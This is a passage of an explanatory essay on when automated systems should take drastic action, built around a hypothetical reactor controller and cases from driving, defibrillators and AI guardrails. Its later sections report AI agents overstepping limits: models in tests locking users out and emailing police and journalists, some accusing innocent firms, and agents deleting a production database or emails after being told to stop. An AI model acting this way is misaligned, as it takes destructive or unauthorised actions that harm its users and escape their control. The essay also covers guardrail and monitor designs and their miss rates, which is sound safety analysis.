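1 − (1 − β)/v.

Here v is the prior weight of an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until the event happens, after which every reward is zero forever. No observation before the event can count against that world, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it among its plausible models and avoids the event. Nobody has to describe the event in advance or know that it is bad. But if v is one in a million, a 95% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999995.

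In an emergency, every option may be unprecedented. If the reactor has never had a runaway reaction, quenching one and letting one continue are both untried. A sufficiently pessimistic agent's plausible models will include one in which quenching brings ruin and another in which waiting does. Every plan then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent calls the mentor. But the mentor may not answer in time, and may never have seen a runaway either.

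Computing the agent is also practical only for very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter mention experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### Comparing harm with the harm of abstaining

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions but has no goals, as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would reject actions whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. But if a question assumes something with a probability of practically zero, the answer is mathematically undefined, and the proposal lets the guardrail reject the question. This might include questions about an unheard-of combination of faults in the reactor.

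Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use a relative test. Their guardrail asks how much an output would raise the log-odds of harm compared with abstaining:

logit P(harm if it acts) − logit P(harm if it abstains),

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). It withholds the output if the increase reaches a set limit.

For the reactor's averaged models, this test is more useful than a fixed threshold. Under these models, the chance of harm is 2.02% for waiting, 3.4% for quenching and 1.01% for reducing power, so a fixed threshold of 1% would block all three. If abstaining means waiting, quenching raises the log-odds of harm by 0.53, while reducing power lowers them and so passes the test.

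But the test can never block waiting, because it would be comparing waiting with itself. It also permits larger increases in risk when the danger is already high. Raising the chance of an explosion from one in a million to two in a million adds 0.69 to the log-odds. Raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41, although this adds 500 million currency units to the expected cost, compared with 5,000 for the smaller increase.

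Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume that abstaining is the conservative choice. They write that where abstaining is itself risky, the appropriate threshold "requires separate analysis", and that a system that takes actions needs a conservative default. If the reactor's owners make reducing power the default, waiting raises the log-odds by 0.70 and the guardrail can block it. If the controller can only wait or quench, neither default is clearly conservative.

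The paper's main theorem concerns a different question, which is how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. Its upper bound on that probability is the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group with similar training error. The other is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot can gradually harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

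A single error may be enough to blow up the reactor, and on the same assumptions it has a 1% chance. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. The theorem measures danger against the best prediction from the available data, not against the truth, and does not settle whether the data are good enough to reveal the hazard. A predictor that outputs 0.8% because nothing in its data points to the true 2% would therefore not count as dangerous for underestimating the risk.

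They also recommend abstaining in safety-critical situations when uncertainty is large. That is good advice for a system that answers questions, but a system that abstains during a runaway reaction could allow an explosion.

### How much do guardrails block in practice?

Guardrails tested on more realistic agents use simpler estimates of harm. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) records an agent's past runs and reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It counts how often one combination of facts follows another and uses the counts to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe. The guardrail intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

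In simulated household tasks, adding a warning to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept task completion at 80% of its original level. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but lowered task completion further. In simulated driving, stricter thresholds gave earlier warnings. The warning came 0.3 seconds before one collision when the guardrail required a 30% chance of staying safe, and 24 seconds before it when the guardrail required 70%.

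The driving estimates came from 30 runs per scenario, far fewer than a formal guarantee needs. With so little data, how the method treats events that have never occurred can determine the result. By default, it counts every possible transition as having happened one extra time. If an agent has been in a state 30 times and three things could happen next, including a disaster that has never occurred, the estimated chance of disaster is 1/33, or about 3%. For driving, the researchers used raw frequencies, which would make that estimate zero. The two approaches would lead to opposite decisions at the reactor.

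A shortage of dangerous examples can also force a guardrail to block everything. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) had 23 AI judges score 132 short instructions for an AI agent, 35 of which were violations. Ray then set each judge's threshold with a standard method that guarantees a maximum rate of missed violations. With the maximum set at 5%, every judge's threshold blocked everything.

This is because Ray used about half of the violations, 17 or 18, to set each threshold, which is too few to guarantee the target. By the usual formula, the lowest miss rate that n examples can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), even if the judge catches all of them. For 18 examples that is 5.3%, just above the target. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 1% takes at least 99 examples, so the reactor's owners would need at least 99 emergencies that they knew would have ended in an explosion.

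With the target relaxed to 10%, some judges let instructions through, but the one based on Gemma-2-9B still blocked 78% of harmless instructions. In a separate live test, a guardrail blocked 78% of an agent's actions. Successful attacks on the agent fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. A few attacks succeeded only with a guardrail in place, because blocking one action changes what the agent tries next. Records made before a guardrail is installed therefore can't fully show what its effects will be.

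*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that for some policies, a guardrail that blocks every forbidden output of a language model must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The proof does not show how often this happens in practice. The paper adds that even a guardrail that prevents every unsafe output could create risk through what it blocks. The reactor's guardrail would do so if it blocked a needed quench.

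The guardrail in *DreamGuard* (2026) has a response between allowing and blocking, called "hold", for cases where the evidence is weak or risk has built up over several steps. A hold interrupts the agent and triggers a conservative intervention, which at the reactor could mean reducing power.

### With almost no emergencies to learn from

The 2024 bound holds from the first day, even when data are scarce, if the true theory is on the list and α is low enough. But without data, the bound depends entirely on the engineers' prior weights, so it amounts to the worst-case rule with a cutoff for unlikely models.

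For the original reactor, the model with three quarters of the weight gives a 0.8% chance of an explosion, and the model with the remaining quarter gives 5.6%. To be 95% sure of the bound even if the second model is true, the owners need an α just below 0.0125. The bound on the chance of an explosion is then 5.6%, well above the 1% action threshold, so the guardrail blocks the option of holding back and the controller quenches the reactor.

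If the first model is true, excluding the second takes 66 harmless emergencies in a row, or about thirteen years. A controller that averaged the two models would switch to holding back after 42. But both controllers quench in every emergency, so neither would collect that evidence, and the guardrail's bound would stay at 5.6% indefinitely.

A laboratory experiment at the temperatures of a runaway reaction could lower the estimate the AI acts on without putting the plant at risk. A single result 27 times as probable under the 0.8% model as under the 5.6% model would exclude the 5.6% model as surely as the 66 emergencies would.

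## What has happened when machines acted by themselves in emergencies?

Cars, aircraft and implanted heart devices have acted by themselves in emergencies for years. Their designers usually give them rules, such as "wait one second before braking hard" or "pull over after a collision", rather than having them calculate a probability of harm and compare it with C/L. Each rule contains a judgment about how likely the harm is and how bad a false alarm would be. Crash investigations and medical trials have shown how some of those judgments turned out.

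### Uber's one-second delay

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a test operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

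| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Detected the woman and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched the label back and forth between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | 45 | Changed the label to "bicycle" and predicted that it would stay out of the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 | Changed the label to "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
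| 1.2 | 43 | Changed the label back to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 41 | Ended the delay, sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | Handed over control as the operator took the wheel |

The software gave each object one label at a time and discarded the object's earlier positions whenever the label changed. It therefore kept treating a woman walking steadily towards the car's lane as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane. The relabelling was a sign of model uncertainty, but it did not make the car slow down.

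Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a faster change in braking than a set limit. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The software did not warn the operator when this one-second delay began. If a collision was still avoidable after the delay, the car braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed. Otherwise it only sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

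In Tempe, the delay used up nearly all the time available. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. Police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. If it had started to brake at the start of the delay, with the brakes taking 0.2 seconds to respond and then working at full force, it would have hit her at about 14 mph. By the end of the delay it was 3.5 metres away, and with instant full braking it would still have hit her at about 36 mph.

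The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. In 17 of them, braking gave her time to get past the car, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But the simulated system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only slightly before Uber's software had recognised the emergency.

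Uber relied on the operator as the fallback. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and on her last trip she spent about a third of the driving time looking down at where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and its failure to guard against complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

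Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Such driving can produce many false alarms but very few real emergencies, so engineers can learn from it how much harm needless braking does, but almost nothing about the harm from delayed braking. The cars had also been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Needless braking can cause such crashes, although the count does not show how many it caused.

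After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's recorded path when its label changes and to brake hard even when braking can only soften an impact. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own software was driving.

### A delay that helped heart patients

Waiting before acting is not always a mistake. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator monitors a patient's heartbeat and treats dangerously fast rhythms that start in the heart's lower chambers. It uses either a series of quick, weak pulses, called pacing, or a strong shock. Fast rhythms that start in the upper chambers are usually less dangerous, and when the device treats one, doctors call the treatment inappropriate, which is roughly a false alarm.

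The MADIT-RIT trial tested whether the devices acted too quickly. Researchers randomly assigned 1,500 patients who had never had a dangerous rhythm of this kind to one of three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. The results come from the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012).

| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
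|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Wait at 170–199 beats per minute | 2.5 s | No treatment | 60 s |
| Wait at 200–249 | 1 s | 2.5 s | 12 s |
| Wait at 250 or more | 1 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Had inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Had an inappropriate shock | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Had appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Fainted | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

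Inappropriate treatment fell by at least three quarters in both new groups. Most of the reduction was in pacing, and the differences in shocks were small enough to be due to chance.

The death rate in the high-rate group was 0.45 times that in the conventional group, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 0.85. For the delayed group, the range just includes 1, which would mean no effect. Few patients died, about 16 in the high-rate group and 34 in the conventional group. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 630 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, so this one was somewhat too small to settle the question. The American College of Cardiology says the results suggest a hypothesis that needs further study.

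The fall in appropriate treatment may be the most interesting result. Devices with the new settings treated far fewer dangerous-looking rhythms, yet their patients did not faint or die more often. Many of those rhythms must have stopped by themselves. A treated patient's record cannot show whether the rhythm would have stopped without treatment, just as a quench hides whether the reactor would have exploded. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, a later review of wearable defibrillators, likewise points out that stopping a fast rhythm does not prove that the patient would otherwise have died. Random assignment solved this problem because researchers could see what happened in the two groups whose devices waited.

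In ADVANCE III, a randomised trial described in *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, devices that observed more heartbeats before acting also gave fewer inappropriate shocks, and patients did not faint more often. The cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff, quoted by Stuart in *AHA*, concluded from MADIT-RIT that doctors should favour "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He accepted that devices programmed this way would miss some important arrhythmias.

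### Why this threshold could be tested

The main reason is that false alarms were common. A fifth of the patients with conventional settings had one in just over a year, so about 70 patients per group would have been enough to detect a fall from 20% to 5%. Fainting and deaths were also easy to count, so the researchers could see the harm from waiting too long as well as from acting too soon.

The trial was ethically acceptable because every device still responded within 2.5 seconds to heart rates of 250 beats per minute or more, so nobody lost protection against the fastest rhythms. The researchers varied the response mainly at lower rates, where doctors doubted the benefit of quick treatment. Doctors could also reprogram a device if a setting turned out badly for a patient.

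The reactor's owners could copy part of this design by varying the controller's delay only in the mildest emergencies. That would be less risky than withholding the quench at random across all emergencies, but with five emergencies a year, it would still take decades to get results.

The trial's delayed setting shortens the wait from 60 seconds to 12 and then to 2.5 as the heart rate rises. Uber's rule, by comparison, was flawed because its delay was always one second and began only when the car needed to brake very hard, which is when the least time remained. In Tempe, the one-second delay began 1.2 seconds before impact.

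### Automatic emergency braking

Many ordinary cars now brake by themselves when a collision seems imminent. Cameras or radar measure how far away the object ahead is and how quickly the gap is closing, and the system usually warns the driver before it brakes.

Rear-end crashes are common enough for researchers to measure the benefit of automatic braking. In a 2017 study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, Jessica Cicchino found that cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often than cars without either. Their rate of such crashes with injuries was 56% lower. In a later study, Cicchino found that systems that detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by 27%, but she found no benefit on unlit roads at night.

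Drivers also complain that their cars brake with nothing in the way. In 2022, the road-safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 1.7 million Hondas after receiving 278 such complaints. Six alleged collisions with minor injuries. These counts are a poor measure of the true rate because most people who experience unexplained braking do not write to a regulator, and some who do may have missed a real hazard.

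False alarms are harder to avoid at high speed. To stop just short of a stationary car, a vehicle travelling at speed v that can brake at a rate a must start when the time to collision is

v / (2a).

A car braking at 9 m/s² must start 0.5 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle at 20 mph, and 1.5 seconds before at 62 mph, to stop in time. Swerving two metres to the side takes about a second at either speed. The automatic braking system can therefore wait at 20 mph until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle, but at 62 mph it has to brake while an attentive driver may still be about to change lanes.

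This matters for a federal standard that NHTSA issued in May 2024. The standard requires new cars and light trucks to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). They must also brake automatically for vehicles at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, and detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

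The rule in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate like those that cover holes during road repairs, which can strongly reflect radar. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The car fails either test if the automatic system adds braking of 0.25 g or more.

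The tests check for two known causes of false alarms, but passing them reveals little about how often a car brakes needlessly in ordinary traffic. That rate is much easier to measure than the risk of a reactor explosion. By the rule of three, 300,000 miles without a false activation would show the rate is below one in 100,000 miles, and a hundred cars could together cover that distance in a few months.

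The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked NHTSA to reconsider. The agency left the standard largely unchanged in November 2024, and the alliance's president, John Bozzella, said the standard would "endlessly" and "unnecessarily" frustrate drivers. The alliance went to court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031. *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's announcement, cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. The 2029 deadline remains in force until the agency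 adopts the change. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the extension an "unnecessary delay" that endangers road users. Almost all new cars already have some form of automatic braking, so the dispute is about how well it must work.

### Pulling up at the last moment

A fighter pilot can fly into the ground after passing out in a hard turn or while concentrating too much on a target. Since 2014, the US Air Force has equipped many of its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to prevent such crashes. The system continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover immediately, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When that path would only just clear the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.

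The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, to stay out of the pilot's way, and to prevent crashes. Acting at the last moment helps meet the second requirement, because a pilot who is conscious and aware of the ground will nearly always have pulled up by then, so an automatic recovery is unlikely to be a false alarm. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, reported in 2019 that the system had saved eight pilots and seven jets.

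This approach works because engineers know from flight tests how an F-16 recovers from a dive, and because the mapped terrain doesn't move. The remaining danger comes from errors in the map or the measured position, so the system adds a safety margin. The reactor's controller could also wait until the last moment to quench the reaction, but only if its engineers knew how fast a runaway reaction accelerates and how quickly the quench takes effect at that stage, and they have hardly any observations of either.

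### Cruise's pull-over

A driverless car also needs a rule for what to do after a collision. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

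*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hit the pedestrian in view of the Cruise car's camera |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car's software stopped tracking her continuously |
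| −0.8 | She entered the Cruise car's lane, when immediate braking would still have avoided her |
| −0.25 | The software ordered braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hit her, and the software classified the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | The car began to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote operators connected to the car |
| 5.8 | The software detected that a wheel was slipping and began to stop the car |
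| 8.8 | The car came to rest |

Exponent found that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car was, according to Carrier Management (2024). The software assessed the impact from its tracking of objects just before the collision, when the car's body largely hid her from its laser sensors. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them.

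Pulling over would often be sensible after a real side impact, because a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks the road and other vehicles may hit it. If a person is under the car, staying still is far safer. Engineers call the stopped state the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. It does not guarantee the lowest risk in every situation.

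The software chose its response based on a single description of the collision. The cost-loss rule shows why the less likely descriptions mattered. Suppose that waiting a minute for a remote operator costs $100 in delays and added risk, and that driving off with someone under the car costs $10 million. The car should wait unless the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 100,000. There was no basis for putting the chance that low, because the car had just made an emergency stop for an unidentified object that its software treated as a possible person.

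The wait might also have been short. The remote operators connected about three seconds after the car first stopped and, on slightly delayed video, saw the woman being thrown onto the hood. Koopman recommends a brief pause for remote help after any detected collision, and a similar staged response would suit the reactor. If nobody answers, the car should stay still.

Koopman suggests that the design may have been influenced by public criticism of Cruise's cars for repeatedly stopping in the street and blocking traffic. NHTSA had also been investigating Cruise for the opposite error, after three reports that its cars braked hard for a vehicle approaching from behind, which then hit them. People were annoyed whenever a stranded car blocked their way, but the danger of moving after a collision stayed hidden until someone was injured.

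Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, it estimated that without a correction, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a human driver. By the rule of three, they would have needed to drive 30 million miles without such a collision to show that the rate was below one per 10 million miles. A single accident had revealed the defect, but Cruise had not driven enough miles to establish how often it would recur.

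California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Which rules had evidence behind them?

The systems differed in how much their designers could learn about each kind of error.

| System | Evidence for the rule | Cost of acting needlessly | Cost of failing to act in time |
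|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's emergency braking | Many test drives, few real emergencies | Abrupt braking, rear-end crashes | A pedestrian's death |
| Heart defibrillators | A randomised trial with 1,500 patients | Unnecessary pacing or shocks, possibly deaths | Fainting or death |
| Emergency braking in ordinary cars | Crash records from large numbers of cars | Annoyed drivers, some rear-end crashes | Crashes that braking would have prevented |
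| F-16 ground avoidance | Flight tests, known physics and terrain | An interrupted manoeuvre | Loss of the pilot and aircraft |
| Cruise's pull-over | A default that its designers assumed was safe | Dragging a pedestrian | A blocked lane, a possible second collision |

Uber assumed that an attentive operator was a safe fallback, and Cruise assumed the same about pulling over. Both designed their rules to reduce a frequent, visible error, which was needless braking at Uber and blocked streets at Cruise. Each rule left people exposed to a much rarer error with far worse consequences. Makers of defibrillators and ordinary emergency brakes had the same incentive to respond to complaints, but they could check whether fewer false alarms led to more deaths or crashes.

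The reactor's owners would face similar pressure. If the controller quenches in all five emergencies a year, they lose 250 million annually. Suppose they tire of this and raise the action threshold so high that the controller never quenches. If the true chance of an explosion is 2% in each emergency, they will lose an average of 500 million a year instead. But any given year has a 90% chance of passing without an explosion, and in such a year the change will seem to have saved them 250 million.

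## What are AI models told to do about drastic actions, and do they do it?

Uber and Cruise wrote rules for one kind of machine and a short list of emergencies. Developers of general-purpose language models do not know in advance what people will connect the models to, so they write general guidance and use it in training. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, although there is little independent advice on how to write them. Two of the best known, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, both discourage models from taking drastic steps on their own judgement.

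### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026 and expects to revise it, as Fortune (2026) reported. It consists mostly of broad standards rather than clear-cut rules, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. A few hard constraints, such as never helping to make weapons that could kill many people, always apply.

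Anthropic asks Claude to take special care with destructive actions when it works without supervision, because mistakes then spread further. A pause for human confirmation is usually most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action, which is an informal version of the option-value argument. If waiting would hold up the work, Claude should look for a way to put the question to a person and carry on with other tasks, or make its choices easy to reverse.

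Anthropic's reasons come from comparing Claude with human professionals. Claude often cannot verify whom it is dealing with or see the wider situation. It may have no colleague to consult, and many people try to deceive it. All copies of a model also share the same weights (the numbers set during training), so their choices are highly correlated and "consistent mistakes compound".

These reasons apply to the reactor too. Someone who can forge the sensor readings can make a controller destroy a healthy reactor. An engineer who misreads a harmless pressure pattern and quenches the reactor at one plant costs the company 50 million. If the company runs a hundred identical controllers and they all misread that pattern, the quenches cost 5,000 million, as much as an explosion.

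An earlier version of the constitution, which became public in late 2025, was more explicit about what caution sacrifices. It told Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue before considering anything more drastic, and to accept a somewhat worse expected outcome for less variance, especially in unfamiliar situations. It summarized this as "If in doubt, don't". In the 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to act against legitimate human oversight even where doing so would be good, and says of the drawbacks, "We hope these costs are small, but they might not be."

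The justification applies even if Claude is right and has good grounds for confidence, because people without its evidence could not tell that case from one in which it had gone wrong. The reactor's owners have the same problem with the controller's 2% figure, even if it is correct.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. The foundational value is faithfulness to what people intend, and the others are minimising harm, honesty with transparency, support for people's own agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises minimising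 harm as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new Model Spec with the previous version. OpenAI wants a model to warn people about consequences they may have overlooked but leave the choice to them, even if it predicts that they would change their minds on reflection. OpenAI also wants models to support attempts to correct them or shut them down, and not to evade a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step to another system.

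One change loosens the guidance. The instruction to control and communicate side effects used to be a root-level rule, which only OpenAI can change, but is now a user-level rule, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he reports a Claude model's assessment that it makes no practical difference.

In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) gave reasons for caution that resemble Anthropic's. A model may misunderstand what someone wants, or carry out the task badly. It can limit the damage by asking questions, controlling side effects and staying within bounds. OpenAI also told models not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality, for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity is not a goal for models to pursue autonomously.

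OpenAI's 2025 guidance made an exception for emergencies. It said that a model that becomes aware of an imminent danger to human life should try to address it in a "minimally invasive" way. Calling the fire brigade clearly qualifies, but a quench that ruins a reactor worth 50 million probably does not, even if nothing else would work.

### A ranking in place of a threshold

The cost-loss rule compares a probability with a threshold. Guidance of this kind instead ranks actions by how easily people can undo them, and instructs the model to try the mildest first. The ranking does not use a probability, so an error in the 2% estimate does not affect it, but it also stays the same whether the probability of harm is 2% or 20%.

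The table applies this to the original reactor, whose quench releases no gas. It assumes, as before, that reducing power costs 20 million and halves the chance of an explosion, and that nobody answers the alarm. The figures are average costs in millions.

| Action, mildest first | True chance 0.8% | True chance 2% | True chance 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the alarm and hold back | 40 | 100 | 1,000 |
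| Reduce power | 40 | 70 | 520 |
| Quench | 50 | 50 | 50 |

At 0.8%, the ranking leads to the right choice. At 2%, a controller that only reduces power loses 20 million more than it would by quenching, a small extra loss for not relying on an unchecked number. At 20%, it loses 470 million more, or 950 million more if it can only raise the alarm. The ranking works well when a reversible step removes most of the danger, but badly when only the irreversible step does.

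If the owners have connected the controller to the quench and told it to inject above a stated probability, they have authorised the quench, and neither company's guidance treats it as the model acting alone. The controller would still have reason to ask first if there were time. The case is harder when a model installed to write maintenance reports notices a runaway reaction and finds that it can operate the quench. The guidance then supports waking the operator, calling the emergency services and giving everyone the readings, but gives little support for operating the quench. The owners can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand what the model may do if nobody answers.

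Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Model Spec's new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. A more useful example would be a reactor case where acting and declining to act may both be irreversible.

### When models inferred wrongdoing

Claude Opus 4's system card, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, made this kind of behaviour widely known. When Anthropic gave the model command-line access in tests, along with evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users and an instruction such as "take initiative", it frequently took bold steps, including locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to journalists and the police. In one scenario it worked for a drug company, found evidence of falsified clinical trials and wrote to American regulators.

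The companies and crimes were invented, and the card gives no overall rate. Anthropic wrote that such intervention might be appropriate in principle but could go wrong if the model saw incomplete or misleading information. It advised users to be careful with prompts that invite bold action.

In later tests, reported in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that the frequency of whistleblowing varied widely between model families. Telling a model to act morally raised it substantially, while giving the model a more complex task, or more tools and a detailed workflow, lowered it. A few words in a prompt can therefore change whether a model reports the same evidence of wrongdoing.

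In October 2025, Anthropic introduced Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to test another in simulated situations. In scenarios where companies were doing nothing wrong, some models still tried to expose them for releasing clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. The researchers suggested that the models were responding more to the scenarios' resemblance to a scandal than to the harm involved.

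As with the reactor's alarms, false accusations can outnumber true ones even if the model rarely accuses innocent people. If one conversation in 100,000 reveals a serious fraud, and a model reports 90% of the frauds and one in a thousand of the innocent cases, then in ten million conversations it reports 90 frauds and about 10,000 innocent people. Only 0.9% of its reports are correct. If a false accusation does a tenth as much damage as an unreported fraud, reporting is worthwhile only if at least one report in eleven is correct. For the reactor's quench the break-even figure is 1%, so 0.9% accuracy would almost justify a shutdown. A firm rule against unauthorised reporting is therefore much easier to defend than a firm rule against an emergency shutdown.

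In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to basically rule out, for now, reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Anthropic accepts that such reports could in principle be right once other options have failed, but it thinks that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes would have serious consequences, and that society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI.

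### Do agents ask before they destroy?

Two incidents from 2026 involved no suspected danger. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes a company founder's report in April that a coding agent running Claude Opus had deleted the company's production database and all its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. In February, an agent running on the OpenClaw software began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, and continued after she told it to stop. She said she had told it to confirm before acting. It had followed that instruction on a small test inbox, but lost it when her much larger real inbox overfilled its working memory and the software condensed the contents.

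These are anecdotes, and nobody reports the many times an agent asked first. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents that customers run on its models, about 0.8% of the agents' actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The study also found that on the most complex programming tasks, Anthropic's agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. A Claude model classified the actions, and the study did not measure how often agents asked before taking irreversible ones.

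Asking for permission helps only if the person considers the request. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its requests for permission. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, but people who approve nearly everything may stop reading the requests, much as Uber's operator stopped watching the road.

Anthropic responded with a separate AI check that lets routine actions through and blocks risky ones. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Harmful actions are again scarce in the data, even though many thousands of programmers use the agent every day.

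Lambert argues that a model cannot be its own guardrail, because the control and the thing it controls are in the same place. An instruction in a prompt competes with everything the model learned in training, and may disappear as a conversation gets longer. He puts the controls in the software around the model instead. That would have protected Yue's emails, because the software would have required her confirmation before every deletion, however long the conversation became. At the reactor, the same kind of software would delay a needed quench until a person confirmed it.

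### Learning the rule or learning the test

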